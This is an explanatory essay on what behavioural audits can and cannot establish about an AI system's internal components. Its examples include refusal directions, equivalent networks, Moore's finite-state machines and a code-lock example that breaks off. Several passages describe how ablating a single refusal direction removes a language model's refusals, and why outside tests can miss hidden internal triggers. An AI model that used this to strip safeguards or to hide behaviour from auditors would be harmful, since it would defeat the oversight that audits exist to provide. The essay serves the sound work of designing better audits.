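# Can behavioural audits verify claims about the components of an AI system?

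## What does it mean to say that an AI system has a component?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, often by people outside the company that built it, to find risks or check the company's claims. Outside auditors of proprietary systems have mostly studied the systems' behaviour. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, noted that the voluntary external audits known to the public had mainly studied which outputs followed from which inputs. A behavioural audit, which much of the literature calls a black-box audit, is an examination by an outside party that uses only inputs and outputs.

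Many claims about AI systems say that a system contains something, such as a world model (information that predicts how an environment changes after each action), a goal, or a hidden objective (an aim that shapes the system's behaviour and that the system does not disclose). Whether a behavioural audit can settle such a claim depends first on what the claim means. The word "component" has at least two senses, and in practice a system can have a component in one sense but not in another.

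The systems in dispute are mostly neural networks, above all language models, which take in text and produce text. A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in successive layers. For a given input, each unit produces a number called its activation. The connections between units have weights, which determine how strongly one unit affects the next. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps until the outputs score better. Kästner and Crook point out in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that parts of the network specialise during training in roles that programmers do not usually anticipate. A developer can therefore know the exact layout of a network without knowing what its parts do.

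### Three ways to refuse

Suppose a developer tells an auditor: "this model has a mechanism that refuses dangerous requests". Three quite different machines would make that sentence true.

In one system, a separate program scans each request before it reaches the model. If the request looks dangerous, the program returns a stock refusal and does not pass the request on. The program has its own code, and an engineer could switch it off without changing the model, which might then answer any request.

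In another machine the mechanism is a direction in the activations. At a given layer, the activations for one piece of the text form a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern in which the numbers rise and fall together. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a pattern by averaging activations over two contrasting sets of requests, harmful and harmless, and subtracting one average from the other. Write *r* for the resulting direction, scaled to length one, and *x* for the activations at some point in the network. Two operations then test what *r* does:

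- To remove the direction, replace *x* with *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r*, which leaves everything in *x* except its component along *r*.
- To add the direction, replace *x* with *x* + α*r*, where α sets the strength.

Removal is a form of ablation, which means disabling or replacing a part's activity to see what changes. The unmodified chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers ablated the direction at every layer and position in the text, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions.

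The remaining possibility is that refusal is an effect of the whole network, with no single part that an engineer could remove to stop it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that deliberately makes a model partly like this. Each round of training teaches the model to keep refusing when the directions it learned in earlier rounds are removed, so it has to form a new one. The trained model has a set of directions that can each trigger a refusal alone. These are still countable parts, but suppressing one or a few of them no longer stops the refusals.

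The developer's sentence is true of all these machines because it refers to a functional component, which is a part identified by what it does for the system, regardless of what it is made of or how widely it is spread. A structural component is a part identified by its make-up or location, such as a neuron, a layer or a code module. The filter program is both, which is why software engineers rarely need the distinction. In trained networks, functional components often do not match structural ones. Kästner and Crook observe that the search for working parts often has to go beyond ready-made units like neurons and layers to more scattered ones. These are circuits, which are sets of parts that together carry out a task, and subspaces of the activations, the simplest of which is a single direction.

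Even the number of components can depend on how one picks them out. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) assembled 11 sets of prompts covering different kinds of refusal. Some sets contained dangerous or hateful requests, others contained prompts that were too vague to answer or treated the model as if it had a body, and one contained harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. In Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, each set gave its own direction. The typical cosine between two directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to a right angle. Yet adding any of the 11 made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with much the same trade-off between the two. Judged by addition, there is one control, but ablation gave a different count. Removing the direction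 for safety refusals made those refusals collapse, while the model still refused prompts that were vague, impossible or treated it as having a body at rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. An auditor checking whether "the" refusal mechanism has been removed therefore needs to say which refusals count.

### What a part does and what it is for

In the philosophy of biology and psychology, the account of function closest to the engineer's use comes from *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975). It defines a part's function as its contribution to a capacity of the whole, which is usually called causal-role function. An assembly line, for example, can make a product because each station can do a simpler task and the tasks happen in a certain order. A worker at one station can do many things, but their function on the line is the one that helps explain how the line makes the product.

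For Cummins, a part *x* functions as a φ in a system *s*, relative to an analysis of how *s* can ψ, when *x* can φ in *s* and the analysis is an adequate explanation that relies partly on that ability. In the refusal example, *s* is the model, ψ is refusing dangerous requests, *x* is the direction and φ is marking a request as harmful. The direction therefore has the function of marking requests as harmful if it can mark them and an adequate explanation of how the model can refuse relies partly on that ability.

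The definition does not require that the whole would fail without the part. Cummins gives the example of the left kidney, whose function is to remove waste from the blood, although waste removal does not normally depend on it because there is also a right kidney. Similarly, each of the redundant directions in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* has the function of triggering refusals, although the model would still refuse if any one of them were removed.

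Critics have complained that Cummins's account assigns functions too freely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* collects their examples, such as a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve, or the heart, which contributes to the body's noise as well as to its circulation. Cummins answers that function is relative to the capacity one wants to explain, and that some explanations are hardly worth giving. An explanation is more interesting when the parts are simpler than the whole and different in kind from it, and when more of the explanation depends on how the parts are organised. He admits that this is a matter of degree. The complaint also applies to networks, where a great many units have some effect on any output. Units that supply the comma in "I'm sorry, but I can't help" contribute to refusals, but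 nobody would call them a safeguard.

The rival view ties function to history. The heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a sound, because pumping is the effect that led natural selection to preserve hearts. Ruth Millikan introduced the term "proper function" for this in a 1984 book, and Millikan (2021) treats proper functions and what she calls Cummins functions as two separate notions, both apparently useful in biology. A language model has no biological ancestors, but training is a kind of selection, since it keeps the changes to the weights that improve the score. A part of a network therefore has a selected function if training built or kept the part because of some effect it had.

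Evidence about selected function has to come from the model's history. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied that history in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developer, Ai2, releases saved copies from successive stages of training. The refusal direction in the finished chat model had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest forerunner in the base model, the version before it is trained to behave as an assistant. That is about twice the roughly 0.07 found in a matched comparison with unrelated directions. So the direction largely arose in the later training, which fits the idea that this training made it for refusing, although its late origin cannot by itself show what the training rewarded.

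The two accounts differ on safeguards that fail and on parts that act as safeguards by accident. A direction might form because training rewards refusals, then lose its effect on the output after a later update. On the selected-function view, it is still a refusal mechanism, though a defective one, just as a failing heart is still for pumping. On Cummins's definition, it has lost that function because it can no longer cause refusals. Training might also teach a model to turn away vague questions, and the resulting parts might stop requests for explosives too. Those parts have the function of a safeguard on Cummins's definition, but not on the selected-function view, because they were never selected for it.

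For most safety questions, a part's causal role matters more than its history, because the auditor wants to know what the system will do. A developer's account of what the part was meant for is weak evidence of this, and Cummins listed complex computers among the things whose real and intended functions are likely to diverge. History matters more when someone asks whether a harmful tendency is a side effect or something that training rewarded. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* takes an intermediate position, accepting that functional analysis aims to explain present capacities but suggesting an added constraint from the part's history.

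### One function, many mechanisms

If a component is whatever does a certain job, different things can do that job. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. For example, an artificial pump can replace a heart. Cummins notes that each symbol in a circuit diagram stands for any physical object with the right capacity. Similarly, the filter, the single direction and the diffuse effect are three realisations of refusal. Formal results confirm that systems with the same behaviour can differ inside.

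How much the difference matters depends on what else one wants to infer. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, recalls the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's argument about jade. The name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which are similarly tough and green but are different substances with different causal powers, so a finding about one need not hold for the other. Similarly, three models may refuse the same thousand requests but respond differently to tampering, so their refusals are a poor basis for predicting what an edit will do. If one model relies on a separate filter, someone who steals its weights does not get the filter. If another relies on one direction, someone with its weights can delete that direction with a small edit. Reblitz-Richardson reports that this deletion cut OLMo-3's refusal rate from 0.25 to zero and barely changed its moral judgments (0.73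 against 0.75). Removing refusal from a model with redundant directions should take more work.

In 2011, Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued on similar grounds that a functional analysis is an unfinished description of a mechanism, with the structural details missing. A post announcing their paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, calls such analyses "just elliptical mechanistic explanations". *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* describes the stages they had in mind. Task analysis breaks a complex capacity into simpler ones, so following a recipe becomes reading, recognising ingredients and so on. One can also divide the system into boxes by function, such as a box that stores known faces in a face-recognition system. A full mechanistic explanation then identifies the boxes with actual parts, for instance by locating face storage in a region of the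 brain. For a language model, "it detects harm and then declines" is a task analysis, and "it has a harm detector that feeds a refusal gate" divides the model into boxes. The explanation is complete only once someone has found what the detector and the gate consist of.

A case in Kästner and Crook shows how the missing details can be useful. CLIP is a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that when they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem, and knowing that the label caused the error did not explain why CLIP relied on it. Inside CLIP, researchers found units that respond to both pictures and written words. Knowing about these units explains the error and makes it possible to predict similar errors on objects nobody has tested.

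Some philosophers dispute the claim that every functional analysis is incomplete. Barrett (2014), in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, maintains that psychological explanations can explain even when nothing is known about the underlying neurology, and *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2020) argues that models of object recognition can meet the standards for good explanation without describing a mechanism. Rumana's example, taken from an earlier critic, is a memory experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1969. Participants saw a list of numbers, waited, and then said whether a test number had been on the list. They took equally long whether the answer was yes or no. If they had stopped at the first match, "yes" should have been faster on average, so Sternberg inferred that they checked the whole list every time. He based this claim about an inner process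 entirely on behaviour, and it explains why "no" took no longer than "yes" without referring to neurons.

Rumana addresses the dispute by asking exactly what needs explaining. A functional answer may be enough for a narrow contrast, such as why a response took a certain time and not longer, but an account of everything that made a difference to a particular event must also include the parts. Auditors can sort their questions in the same way. There may be a good functional explanation of why a model refuses requests about poisons but answers questions about medicines. A functional description can't establish whether the refusals will persist after an edit to the weights, because that depends on the details it leaves out.

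### Five claims an auditor may have to check

"The model has a refusal mechanism" can also express claims of different logical forms, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to another.

| Claim | In the refusal example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A capacity is present | The model can refuse a request for a nerve-agent recipe | It never does so, under any suitable conditions |
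| A rate or strength has a bound | It refuses at least 99 in 100 such requests from a stated set | A lower rate on that set |
| A property is absent | No prompt whatever gets the recipe out of it | One prompt that does |
| A part is at a given place | A direction at a certain layer carries the information that a request is harmful | No such information at that layer |
| A part is used in producing the behaviour | The model refuses because of that direction | The direction makes no difference to refusals, even with any back-ups out of action |

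The claims about capacity, rate and absence concern the system as a whole, and people often confuse them. A capacity, in Cummins's sense, is a disposition to do something if certain conditions hold. One clear refusal is good evidence that the system has the capacity to refuse, but little evidence of how often it refuses. A high refusal rate on a thousand prompts doesn't rule out that some other prompt would get the recipe.

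The claims about location and use are about parts of the system. The location claim relies on a distinction that *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* borrows from philosophy of mind, between a representation's content (what it is about, here the harmfulness of a request) and its vehicle (the thing in the network that carries the content). Researchers sometimes use "feature" for both, so readers can mistake a finding that a model tracks harm for a finding about where in the network it does so.

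A part can also carry information that a given behaviour does not depend on. In Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-3, a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, detected moral content with 100% accuracy at each of 25 stages of training. To test whether refusals depend on this information, the study used interchange interventions, which replace some of the activations for one request with those from a closely matched request, and measured how much the refusal changed. Swapping the single direction for harm changed refusals about as much as swapping the whole set of moral directions, and roughly three-quarters of what drives refusal lay outside that set. Refusals therefore made little use of most of the moral information in the model. The result rests on 42 matched pairs in one model, and a comparable check on Llama-3.1-8B found that refusal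 there depended on moral content more broadly. The result does not need to hold for every model to illustrate that a model can contain information without using it for a given behaviour.

### Four kinds of access

The access a developer gives an auditor determines which of the five claims the auditor can check. Casper and colleagues classify this access using a scale from software testing and add one category.

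Behavioural access, which Casper and colleagues call black-box access, lets the auditor choose inputs and study the outputs. Partial internal access (grey-box) adds some internal information, such as the activations of certain units or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Full internal access (white-box) lets the auditor examine the weights and activations, and retrain the model to see what changes. Casper and colleagues also describe a slightly weaker form, in which the auditor can run any analysis indirectly but cannot copy the weights. Documentary access, which they call outside-the-box, covers the record of how people made and deployed the system: source code, training data, design documents and internal test results.

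Documentary access is separate from the other kinds of access. A company could hand over every document and no activations, or the reverse, and how much of each an auditor needs is disputed. The refusal example shows why the two are not interchangeable. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with only behavioural access cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system, so a refusal could have come from either the filter or the model. Access to the model's weights would not necessarily help, because the filter is a separate program whose code may not be included with them. An accurate page of documentation on how the product is put together might answer the question quickly.

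## Must two systems that behave alike work alike inside?

Two systems that behave alike can work quite differently inside. Systems are behaviourally equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same outputs, or the same output probabilities, for every input in that set. Because equivalent systems can have different parts, an auditor with no documents and no access to the weights could not settle every claim about a system's components, even by sending it every possible input and recording every output. The best-known argument that equivalent systems can differ inside concerns a machine that nobody could build, but small networks also show this, and anyone can check them by hand.

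### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever someone types. A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so Block imagines programmers who list every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and store the list in a machine. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

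For an hour, this machine would converse as sensibly as a person. Block nevertheless says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, and that some inner processes rule intelligence out. He does not require those processes to be human-like. He says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but had a very different psychology.

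The obvious objection is that the list would be too long to be practical. Block puts the number of meaningful 20-word sentences at 10¹⁵ and assumes that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his opponents are making a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a counterexample only needs to be logically possible.

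Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a conversation such a table could cover. He assumes that speech carries about 17 bits of information per second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by roughly 100,000. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres wide, could hold enough for 37 seconds of conversation. Making the universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 of a second. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the store reduces the limit to 27 seconds. At a more realistic density, a store one mile in radius could cover less than six seconds.

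These figures don't affect Block's point about the concept of intelligence, but they help an auditor. A device of ordinary size that converses sensibly for an hour, whatever the other party says, can't be a complete table, so it must compute at least some of its replies. Its behaviour and size don't rule out the smaller imitation that Block also describes, which combines a limited set of stored conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot. That program looked for keywords such as "father" and returned a stock reply.

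Other critics dispute what the example proves. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that a fair version of the table must be exhaustive, must not rely on vaguely imagined tricks, and must not come from sentient beings who act out the replies. The last condition would exclude Block's programmers. *Behaviorism and psychologism* contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. An auditor does not need to resolve these disputes, because systems that behave alike can work differently inside even when the definition of intelligence is not at issue.

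### Two networks that add

Two tiny networks, A and B, each add two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Each has two hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. In network A, the first hidden unit holds *x*₁, the second holds *x*₂, and the output adds them. In network B, the first already holds *x*₁ + *x*₂ and the second holds *x*₂, but the output uses only the first. For the input (3, 4), the networks compare as follows.

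| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 holds | 3 | 7 |
| Unit 2 holds | 4 | 4 |
| Output | 7 | 7 |
| Output with unit 2 disabled (set to 0) | 3 | 7 |
| Output with unit 1 disabled (set to 0) | 4 | 0 |

The networks give the same output for every pair of numbers, so no behavioural test could tell them apart. Yet the claim "the output depends on unit 2" is true of A and false of B. A probe would find *x*₂ in unit 2 of both networks, although B does not use it there.

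A general recipe produces such pairs. If *x* is the input, *W* is the matrix of weights into the hidden units and *V* is the matrix of weights out of them, the output is *VWx*. For any invertible matrix *M* (one whose effect another matrix, *M*⁻¹, undoes), replacing *W* with *MW* and *V* with *VM*⁻¹ gives the output *VM*⁻¹*MWx*, which equals *VWx* because *M*⁻¹ and *M* cancel. This can change every hidden activation without changing the function. Network B comes from network A by this recipe when *M* has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The weights out of A's hidden units are (1, 1), and multiplying them by *M*⁻¹ gives (1, 0), so B's output does not depend on unit 2. Because there are infinitely many invertible matrices, infinitely many networks compute the same sum.

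Most networks apply a further step between layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The recipe then works only for certain matrices, for example those that reorder the units or multiply a unit's activation by a positive number. But some parts of a language model have no such step. An attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another, multiplies by one matrix, takes a weighted average over positions and multiplies by a second matrix. Inserting *M* before the average and *M*⁻¹ after it leaves the head's result unchanged. A developer could therefore change many of the numbers inside a model without changing its answers, apart from rounding errors.

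One could object that A and B are the same network described in different coordinates. Disabling unit 2 in A changes the hidden activations from (3, 4) to (3, 0). Setting B's units to (3, 0) also gives an output of 3, although this means changing both units. The contribution of *x*₂ lies on unit 2 alone in A, but along a direction that involves both units equally in B. Someone who studies directions can match every intervention on A with one on B. The two networks therefore have the same functional components, but these are located in different structural components.

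### A loop and a chain

Some systems that behave alike differ by more than a change of coordinates. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pair, whose wiring differs. One system is recurrent, so activity can loop back to the unit it came from. At each step, each of its four units switches on if an odd number of the other three were on. The units are noisy and follow this rule with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The other system is a feed-forward chain, in which activity travels only one way. Its first unit is on with a probability of 0.5, and each later unit copies the one before it with a probability of about 0.697.

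The input is the state of unit 1, and the output is the state two steps later of unit 1 in the recurrent network or unit 3 in the chain. Each unit in the recurrent network responds only to whether a count is odd or even, so two copies of a signal cancel and three have the same effect as one. The starting state of unit 1 reaches the output by three routes, one through each of the other units, while each other unit's starting state reaches it by two. The output therefore equals the input unless an odd number of errors occurs along the way. The chain gets the same result by copying the input twice. He and colleagues chose the chain's reliability so that in both systems the output matches the input with probability 0.577616, whatever state the other units start in.

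The systems still differ in integrated information (φ). Roughly, φ measures how much of a system's power to constrain its own past and next states is lost when the system is cut into parts in the least damaging way. The recurrent network has a φ of 0.28 bits. The chain has a φ of zero because nothing feeds into its first unit, so cutting that unit's incoming connections loses nothing. The example relies only on φ's dependence on internal organisation, not on the contested theory that identifies φ with consciousness.

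The two systems match at a delay of two steps but not at others. When He and colleagues compared unit 1 of the recurrent network with the corresponding unit of the chain after one step, the probabilities of an outcome differed by as much as 0.477. After three steps, the largest difference was 0.074. An auditor who could choose when to read the output could therefore distinguish these two systems by behaviour alone. Systems are behaviourally equivalent only relative to a set of tests, and adding tests can reveal a difference.

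However, He and colleagues also prove that such a pair exists for any delay an auditor fixes in advance. For a recurrent network of *n* units and a delay of *T* steps, one can make *T* + 1 copies of the units and connect each copy to the next. The resulting feed-forward network has *n*(*T* + 1) units, a φ of zero and the same behaviour at that delay. Shieber's objection to Block does not apply here, because this network grows only in proportion to the delay. For example, a four-unit network followed for 100 steps has a feed-forward equivalent of 404 units.

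### Equal accuracy, different circuits

People designed all these examples, which leaves open whether training would produce such differences. He and colleagues also studied trained networks, as part of a theory of what finite experiments can certify about mechanisms. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read sequences of six binary digits and report after each digit whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

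The researchers used interchange interventions to find which units carried the running tally. They gave a network three digits, replaced the activations of some units with those produced by three different digits, then let the network process the rest of the sequence. If its answer matched the replacement digits, the chosen units had carried the tally. The researchers tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of digits. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen networks and four units in one network. The task only requires a network to remember whether the count is odd or even, but the networks divided this memory among their units in different ways.

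The same team compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small, an early language model, with five other models of the same design. Those five were trained with the same recipe and differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The models had to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. At the 90% threshold, GPT-2 small needed three of its 144 attention heads to carry the answer. The other five needed two each. In each of those five, exactly one pair of heads was enough, and no two models had the same pair.

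This last difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The heads work side by side and the network adds up their results, so swapping two of them changes nothing. In all five models, the pair consists of one head from layer 8 and one from layer 9 or 10, which suggests a similar arrangement under different labels.

The number of heads also depends on the threshold. When He and colleagues raised it from 90% to 95%, three of the five models still needed two heads, but the other two needed three. In those two, the best pair had barely passed the 90% threshold, succeeding 90.7% and 90.5% of the time. Another result is harder to attribute to labels or a borderline score. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. At the 90% threshold, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads, while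 the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models needed exactly three. The best set in each model succeeded on more than 97% of fresh prompts.

Equal accuracy is a weaker condition than behavioural equivalence. Two models that each answer 99% of prompts correctly may fail on different ones, and even two models with perfect accuracy may assign different probabilities to their answers. These comparisons therefore show that a high score does not determine which circuit a model uses, but not that models with identical output probabilities would differ as much internally.

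### The clock and the pizza

Output probabilities matter in a well-known case where researchers worked out the algorithms themselves. Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as on a clock face, where ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add the numbers 0 to 58, wrapping round at 59. The networks usually learned to represent the numbers as points on circles, with the number *a* at an angle of *wa*. Here *w* is a whole number of 59ths of a full turn, and it differs from circle to circle. From there, two networks with different designs found the sum in different ways:

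- The "clock" method adds the angles. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points and combines the products, using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, to get the point at angle *w*(*a* + *b*). Its score for a candidate answer *c* is cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.
- The "pizza" method averages the two points. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint. This requires taking an absolute value but no multiplication of the inputs. The score for *c* is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

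The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance from the midpoint to the centre. When *a* and *b* are almost opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the others. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the clock network got them all right.

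The two networks learned different methods because their attention differed. The clock network had ordinary attention, which can multiply its inputs, while the pizza network gave both numbers a fixed, equal weight. For individual circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the output scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

The two methods can give the same answers while giving the candidate answers different scores. An auditor who saw every candidate's score, as well as the final choice, could check whether the score of the correct answer changed with the distance between *a* and *b*. Zhong and colleagues built a measure of this that runs from 0 to 1, with low values indicating the pizza method. The measure was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network, so in this case richer outputs give evidence about the mechanism.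 But the researchers knew what to look for only because they had already worked out both methods, and they also found networks that used neither.

Part of the pizza account was itself behavioural. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed one step, in which a layer doubles the angle of the midpoint, by listing that layer's outputs for all possible inputs. This showed what the layer does, but not how it does it. The later study looked inside the layer to find out.

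Other researchers have since questioned whether the clock and the pizza are two different algorithms. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result in number theory that lets one identify a number from its remainders after division by several others. In one pizza network, a group of neurons repeats its response about every four numbers, so a neuron that responds strongly to *a* also responds strongly to *a* + 4 and *a* − 4. Such a group narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and groups with different spacings together single out one. The clock network shows the same pattern. On this account the two networks still differ at a lower level, which is compatible with the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured.

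In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) treat all the neurons that belong to one learned representation as a single object and study its shape. After comparing hundreds of circuits, they conclude that networks with fixed attention and networks with trainable attention implement the same algorithm through representations of equivalent shape. They explicitly reject the earlier conclusion that the two designs produce distinct circuits. They disagree with Zhong and colleagues partly about what to compare, since analysing whole groups of neurons can reveal a common pattern that analysing separate neurons and weights would miss.

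### The same at what level?

It makes little sense, then, to ask whether two systems have the same mechanism without saying how finely they are being described. An observer can state the level of description exactly by listing which changes they may make to a system and which results they may read. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, begin with a standard that lets the observer change only inputs and read only outputs. It treats two internal states as the same if they would lead to the same outputs under every possible sequence of future inputs. By this standard, a lookup table, a recurrent network and a feed-forward copy of that network all have the same structure if their complete input-output behaviour is the same. Kanai and Ma argue that this is too coarse for questions about consciousness, because some theories tie consciousness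 to features such as recurrence. They therefore also let the observer change and read the system's internal parts.

The adding networks A and B can accurately be described as the same or different, depending on what the observer may see and change. They are the same if the observer sees only inputs and outputs, but different if the observer may also disable single units. They are again the same if the observer may change any combination of units and looks for matching effects.

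Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define an interpretation as an account of a model's algorithm at a chosen level of description. They report that trying to define sameness without choosing a level leads to pathological results. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. To test for equivalence, they alter parts of a model that play no role in the task, then check whether the altered copies' internal representations can be told apart from those of a second model. The test ignores differences that a linear transformation would remove, so it would ignore the difference between A's hidden activations and B's.

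Sun and Toneva tried the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. They hand-coded six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They generated 100 networks from each algorithm, and all 600 were more than 96% accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting network and one counting network averaged 0.01. The test thus distinguished sorting from counting and also detected the smaller differences between sorting algorithms. Its results depend on identifying the irrelevant parts correctly, which requires access to the internals.

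The same ambiguity can affect a safety claim. A developer might say that an updated model has "the same refusal mechanism" as the one an auditor examined. This could mean that the updated model refuses the same requests, uses an equivalent direction in different coordinates, or uses the same units with the same weights. If the developer means an equivalent direction, the auditor would have to find that direction in the updated model before testing it.

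## How much can outside tests prove about inner organisation?

Outside tests can prove a good deal about a system's inner organisation if the auditor already knows what kind of system it is. The clearest results concern finite-state machines, which are idealised devices with a limited number of internal states. After each input, the machine gives an output and moves to a next state, which may be the same one. Both the output and the next state depend only on the input and the current state. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push then lets one person through and locks it again.

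Someone who saw only the coins, the pushes and the people passing through a turnstile could work out that it has at least two internal states, because a push fails before a coin and succeeds after one. But they couldn't tell whether a steel bolt or a line of code makes the difference.

### What a finite experiment leaves open

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore asked in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by choosing its inputs and recording its outputs. He proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, there is another machine that would have given the same results but behaves differently in some further experiment. For example, if the longest run in the experiment had 50 inputs, the other machine could copy the first for 50 inputs, counting as it goes, and do something else at the 51st.

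Tests can prove more if the experimenter knows that the machine has at most *n* states and can return it to its starting state. If two machines of this size behave differently at all, they give different outputs for some sequence of no more than 2*n* − 1 inputs. We can prove this by pooling the states of both machines, at most 2*n* in total, and grouping those that give the same outputs for every input sequence of a given length. Sequences of one input divide the states into at least two groups, unless all the states always behave alike. Each time the sequences get one input longer, either a group splits or the grouping stays the same, and once it stays the same, it never changes again. Since there can't be more than 2*n* groups, the splitting ends by length 2*n* − 1.

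For the turnstile, *n* is 2, so three inputs are enough. Someone who knows that a device has at most two states and accepts only coins and pushes can try all eight sequences of three inputs and then predict all its later behaviour. But the number of sequences rises steeply, and a device with ten states and ten kinds of input would require 10¹⁹.

The ability to restart the machine matters too, because a test can destroy the evidence that another test needs. Suppose a device has three states, A, B and C, and two buttons:

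- The left button lights a lamp only in state A. It also moves the device from C to B.
- The right button lights the lamp only in state C. It also moves the device from B to A.

Any two of the states respond differently to at least one button. Yet an experimenter who presses the left button and sees no light cannot tell whether the device started in B or C, because it is now in B either way. Pressing the right button first similarly makes it impossible to tell whether the device started in A or B. Auditors of a chat model can usually open a fresh conversation, but a system that keeps notes between sessions may not return to its earlier state after a test.

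### The smallest equivalent machine

Suppose an auditor somehow knew a machine's complete behaviour. The auditor could then apply the standard that Kanai and Ma start from, which treats two internal states as the same if no future inputs could reveal a difference between them. Merging these states gives the smallest machine with that behaviour. Moore proved that this machine is unique apart from the names of its states, provided that the original can get from any of its states to any other. Complete behaviour therefore identifies something internal, the distinctions between past inputs that the machine must preserve to respond as it does.

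He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a count was odd or even. The smallest machine that can do this has two states, so behaviour is enough to prove that each network preserves the distinction between odd and even, but it doesn't show how many units carry that distinction.

A real machine can also have more states than the smallest machine that behaves the same way. For example, a device might count ones up to three and then start again from zero, but report only whether the count is odd or even. It has four states, but counts of zero and two lead to the same reports whatever comes next, as do counts of one and three, so the smallest equivalent machine has only two. No outside test can therefore confirm a developer's claim that the device counts to three, though examining its design might.

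Even when every state can be detected from behaviour, the states need not correspond to separate parts. Suppose the device reports the full count. One builder could store the count on a dial with four positions. Another could use two on-off switches, one for whether the count is odd and one for whether it is at least two. Both devices have the same four functional states, meaning states that an observer identifies by their effect on later outputs. But only the second device has a part that stores just whether the count is odd.

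### A lock with a million codes

Even a machine with very few states can be hard to identify. Consider a machine that reads digits one at a time and does not respond until it receives one particular six-digit code, which switches it to another mode. It needs only seven states: one for each number of correct digits so far, from none to five, and one for the other mode. A machine that never responds to any digits needs a single state.

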